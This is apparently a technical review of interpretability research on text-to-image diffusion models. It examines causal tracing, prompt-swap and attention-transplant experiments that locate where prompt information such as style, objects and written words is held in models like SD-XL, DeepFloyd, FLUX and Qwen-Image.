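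$$W_K \begin{pmatrix} c^{A} \\ c^{B} \end{pmatrix} = W_K^{A}\,c^{A} + W_K^{B}\,c^{B}$$

The same holds for the values. Suppose a trace corrupts the subject in both encoders and then restores one layer in the smaller one. Even if this repairs $c^{A}$ perfectly, the term from $c^{B}$ is still corrupted, so the U-Net receives a mix of clean and corrupted information. SD-XL also feeds a summary vector from the larger encoder into the ResNet layers, along with the step number, which gives that encoder a second way to affect the image.

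This is an inference from the architecture. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues do not explain how they applied the noise and restoration to two encoders. If they restored one layer of one encoder at a time, the trace would not detect an early causal state like Stable Diffusion 2.1's even if both encoders had one.

A fairer test would restore the first self-attention layer in both encoders at once. If that recovered the picture, the missing state would be an artifact of the one-layer rule. Otherwise, SD-XL would differ from the earlier models in a way that the rule doesn't explain.

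### DeepFloyd's U-Net

Tracing found no strong causal state in DeepFloyd's U-Net. For the example prompt "A dog in a forest", none of the restored layers shown brings back the clean picture.

This result is surprising. The paper lists no attention layers in the last of DeepFloyd's four up-blocks, so nothing after that block's final ResNet layer uses the prompt. Restoring this layer should therefore bring back the clean picture, if only because doing so is nearly the same as copying the final noise predictions.

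Perhaps the trace skipped that layer, or the clean and restored runs used different random noise. DeepFloyd also generates a small image first and then enlarges it with other networks, which may have received the corrupted prompt. Until someone rules out these explanations, the null result is weak evidence about how DeepFloyd represents objects.

### Two-way attention in T5

DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, has no causal mask, so every token in "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", including "airplane", can attend to "gogh" from the first layer. Information about the painter can therefore be stored at any token in the sentence.

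This also means that noise can reach every position in T5 within one layer, whereas in CLIP the vectors before the subject stay clean. Restoring the first self-attention layer at "gogh" repairs one vector, but noise from the same two words has already reached all the others.

The last subject token may also be the wrong one to examine. Kaplan and colleagues tested FLUX-schnell, which also uses T5, and found that the middle token of "pelican", rather than the last, produced the bird.

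Basu, Rezaei and colleagues use the same property to explain why LocoEdit, their cross-attention edit, failed on DeepFloyd. The edit changes what the U-Net reads from the last subject token. They suggest that with T5, other tokens still supply the old style, and that editing every token would destroy too much other information. They present this as a hypothesis and support it with maps of T5's attention for one prompt.

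The hypothesis would explain an edit that leaves Van Gogh's style in place, but the edited DeepFloyd produced pictures that no longer made sense, which looks more like damage than an incomplete edit. One possible cause is the penalty on weight changes, which was 0.01 for every model. The right penalty depends on the length of the text vectors, and T5's vectors may differ a lot in length from CLIP's.

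### Does it take a single CLIP encoder?

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a unique causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself. This matches all the models they discuss, but the two exceptions, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, are not enough to identify the cause. SD-XL differs in the number of encoders. DeepFloyd uses a different type of encoder, with a different attention direction and different training, and its denoiser works on pixels instead of a compressed latent.

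The results fit a different rule equally well. The state may appear in any text encoder with one-way attention, but be hidden in SD-XL because SD-XL has two such encoders. A researcher could distinguish the two rules by tracing a recent generator whose only text encoder is an ordinary language model with one-way attention, such as SANA or Qwen-Image. Finding a single early state in one of these generators would show that CLIP is not required.

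### Prompt swaps in the same models

Swapping the prompt in a few cross-attention layers of a clean run gave clearer results than tracing did. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found that two to five neighbouring layers controlled each attribute, and the table shows the first of those layers. OpenJourney is a fine-tuned model with the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column shows the share of human ratings that were 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning a large change.

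| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 58% |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 43% |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 50% |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 or 16 | Not stated | 6 or 12 | Not rated |

OpenJourney's layers match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 exactly, so fine-tuning on new pictures did not move them. In DeepFloyd the layers depend on the prompt. Van Gogh's style starts at layer 12 and Monet's at 16, while the British monarch starts at 6 and the US president at 12.

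DeepFloyd therefore has places where changing the text changes the picture, even though restoring single layers revealed none. The two results are compatible, as they are in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that control the words written in an image, such as the word on a sign. They ran the model on one prompt and saved the keys and values that its attention layers computed from that prompt. They then copied these into a run with another prompt, one layer at a time, and used a text-recognition program to read the sign.

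They identified three of 70 layers in SD-XL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd, and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer instead of a U-Net. In each model, the identified layers contain less than 1% of the parameters.

These layers control the word to varying degrees. The scores below measure the character overlap between a word and what the program read. The middle column is a baseline, which is needed because two different words can share letters.

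| Model | Original word, no change | New word, no change | New word, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 0.354 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.554 | 0.244 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.544 | 0.231 | 0.333 |

Copying closed about 80% of the gap between the first two columns in SD-XL, 75% in DeepFloyd and 33% in Stable Diffusion 3. The single layer in Stable Diffusion 3 has an effect, but most of the control over the word seems to lie elsewhere or to need several layers.

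This experiment is the closest of the newer ones to causal tracing, because it copies activations from one run into another and checks whether an attribute appears. But both prompts are intact, it copies only text keys and values, and the only attribute it tests is written words. It therefore does not replicate the trace in any of the three models.

### When text and image share a transformer

In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer reads the same text vectors, $c$, which the denoiser never changes. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image use joint attention instead. Text and image tokens sit in one sequence, attend to each other, and both come out of each block changed. With $x$ for the image tokens:

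$$\text{U-Net: } x^{(l+1)} = f_l\big(x^{(l)}, c\big) \qquad\quad \text{Joint attention: } \big(x^{(l+1)}, c^{(l+1)}\big) = f_l\big(x^{(l)}, c^{(l)}\big)$$

These models still have separate text encoders, but the denoiser continues to encode the text. By the middle of the denoiser, a text token can contain information about the partly generated image, so the division between text encoder and U-Net no longer describes where text processing happens.

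With joint attention, the corrupted prompt enters once per denoising step, at the first block, instead of at every cross-attention layer, and a repair to a text token carries through to all later blocks. If closeness to the noise explains CLIP's early causal state, the text tokens in a transformer with joint attention should also have their strongest causal states in the early blocks. This prediction is an inference, and testing it would require tracing the text encoder, the text tokens and the image tokens separately.

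Not every transformer generator works this way. PixArt-α and SANA keep ordinary cross-attention, so their text vectors stay fixed as in a U-Net.

### Which blocks bring in the prompt

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, compared PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. They ranked the blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image through attention. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the contribution is

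$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. A word can therefore receive a lot of attention and still score low if the values it passes on are small.

Zarei and colleagues tested whether the picture depends on the blocks with the largest contributions, since a large contribution alone does not prove that it does. They gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", and gave the other blocks the original prompt.

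In PixArt-α, doing this in four of the 28 blocks made about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognizable to an automatic style measure. Van Gogh's style was among the most persistent and took around 12 blocks. His style is the usual example in this literature, but it may be spread across unusually many blocks, at least in this model.

The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA but were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, the swap removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more effectively than animals.

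The ranking is a useful shortcut but does not always find the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues also tried every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks that ranked highest. Like the prompt swap in U-Nets, this experiment is not a restoration test.

### When the text matters

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied how features influence each other in FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates an image in four steps. They replaced the MLPs in 16 of its blocks with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognizable things, such as cats' eyes. The researchers held the attention weights fixed so that they could calculate how much each earlier feature added to a later one.

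They did this for 20 image features at each step. At the first step, 89.9% of the influence in the resulting graphs came from the text tokens, compared with only 5.4% at the last step. The same shift appeared in FLUX.1 [dev]. It was only partial in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where 36.1% still came from text at the last step.

An intervention supported this timing. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. By then the image tokens evidently held enough information about the cat for the model to finish generating it without those features.

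The graphs leave out FLUX's last 38 blocks, and for image features about 30% of the influence was error that the transcoders or the shortened graph could not explain. These gaps matter less for the timing result, because Mazur and colleagues judged it from finished images made with the whole model. Their intervention rescales features rather than restoring activations from a clean run, so it does not replicate causal tracing either. Still, the result suggests that a trace of FLUX should restore activations at separate steps, since text and image tokens change roles so quickly.

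### Where the prompt is held in Qwen-Image

In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found an unexpected role for tokens that the user never typed. Qwen-Image encodes prompts with a chat model, which wraps them in fixed formatting. The denoiser receives the prompt's words and five formatting tokens that follow them, such as the marker that ends the user's turn.

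At the encoder's output, these tokens contain almost no information about the prompt. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts barely changed most pictures (median similarity 0.99). Yet on short prompts, averaging about eight tokens, they received 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to text inside the denoiser.

Li and colleagues tested where the formatting tokens get their content by blocking parts of their attention while the model drew an apple in a single denoising step. The apple still appeared when the tokens could not attend to the prompt, but it disappeared when they could not attend to the image during the first two blocks. Blocking attention to the image in only the first block had little effect. The researchers concluded that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in block 1, and that the formatting tokens get it from the image in block 2 and hold it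 for later blocks.

They then ran the model on the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the banana did not transfer. Tests on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo gave similar results.

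This resembles tracing with a different prompt in place of noise, but each transplant copies many heads at once, including their image tokens. Those tokens may already contain a partly formed banana, and U-Net traces are hard to interpret for the same reason.

In a further experiment in the appendix, Li and colleagues copied only the text side, either all the prompt tokens or all the formatting tokens, and neither ever produced a banana. Copying the formatting tokens soon disrupted the apple, and the picture became more like what the model draws without a prompt. The formatting tokens may be necessary to keep the apple, but they are not enough to specify a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's identity.

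They also describe the heads that attend most to the prompt as causally inert, partly because silencing 288 of them lowered a prompt accuracy score only from 76.1 to 75.5. Silencing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3. But they left every head on for the first 20% of the denoising steps, when the prompt has the most influence in FLUX. The heads could be essential during those steps even if removing them later has little effect.
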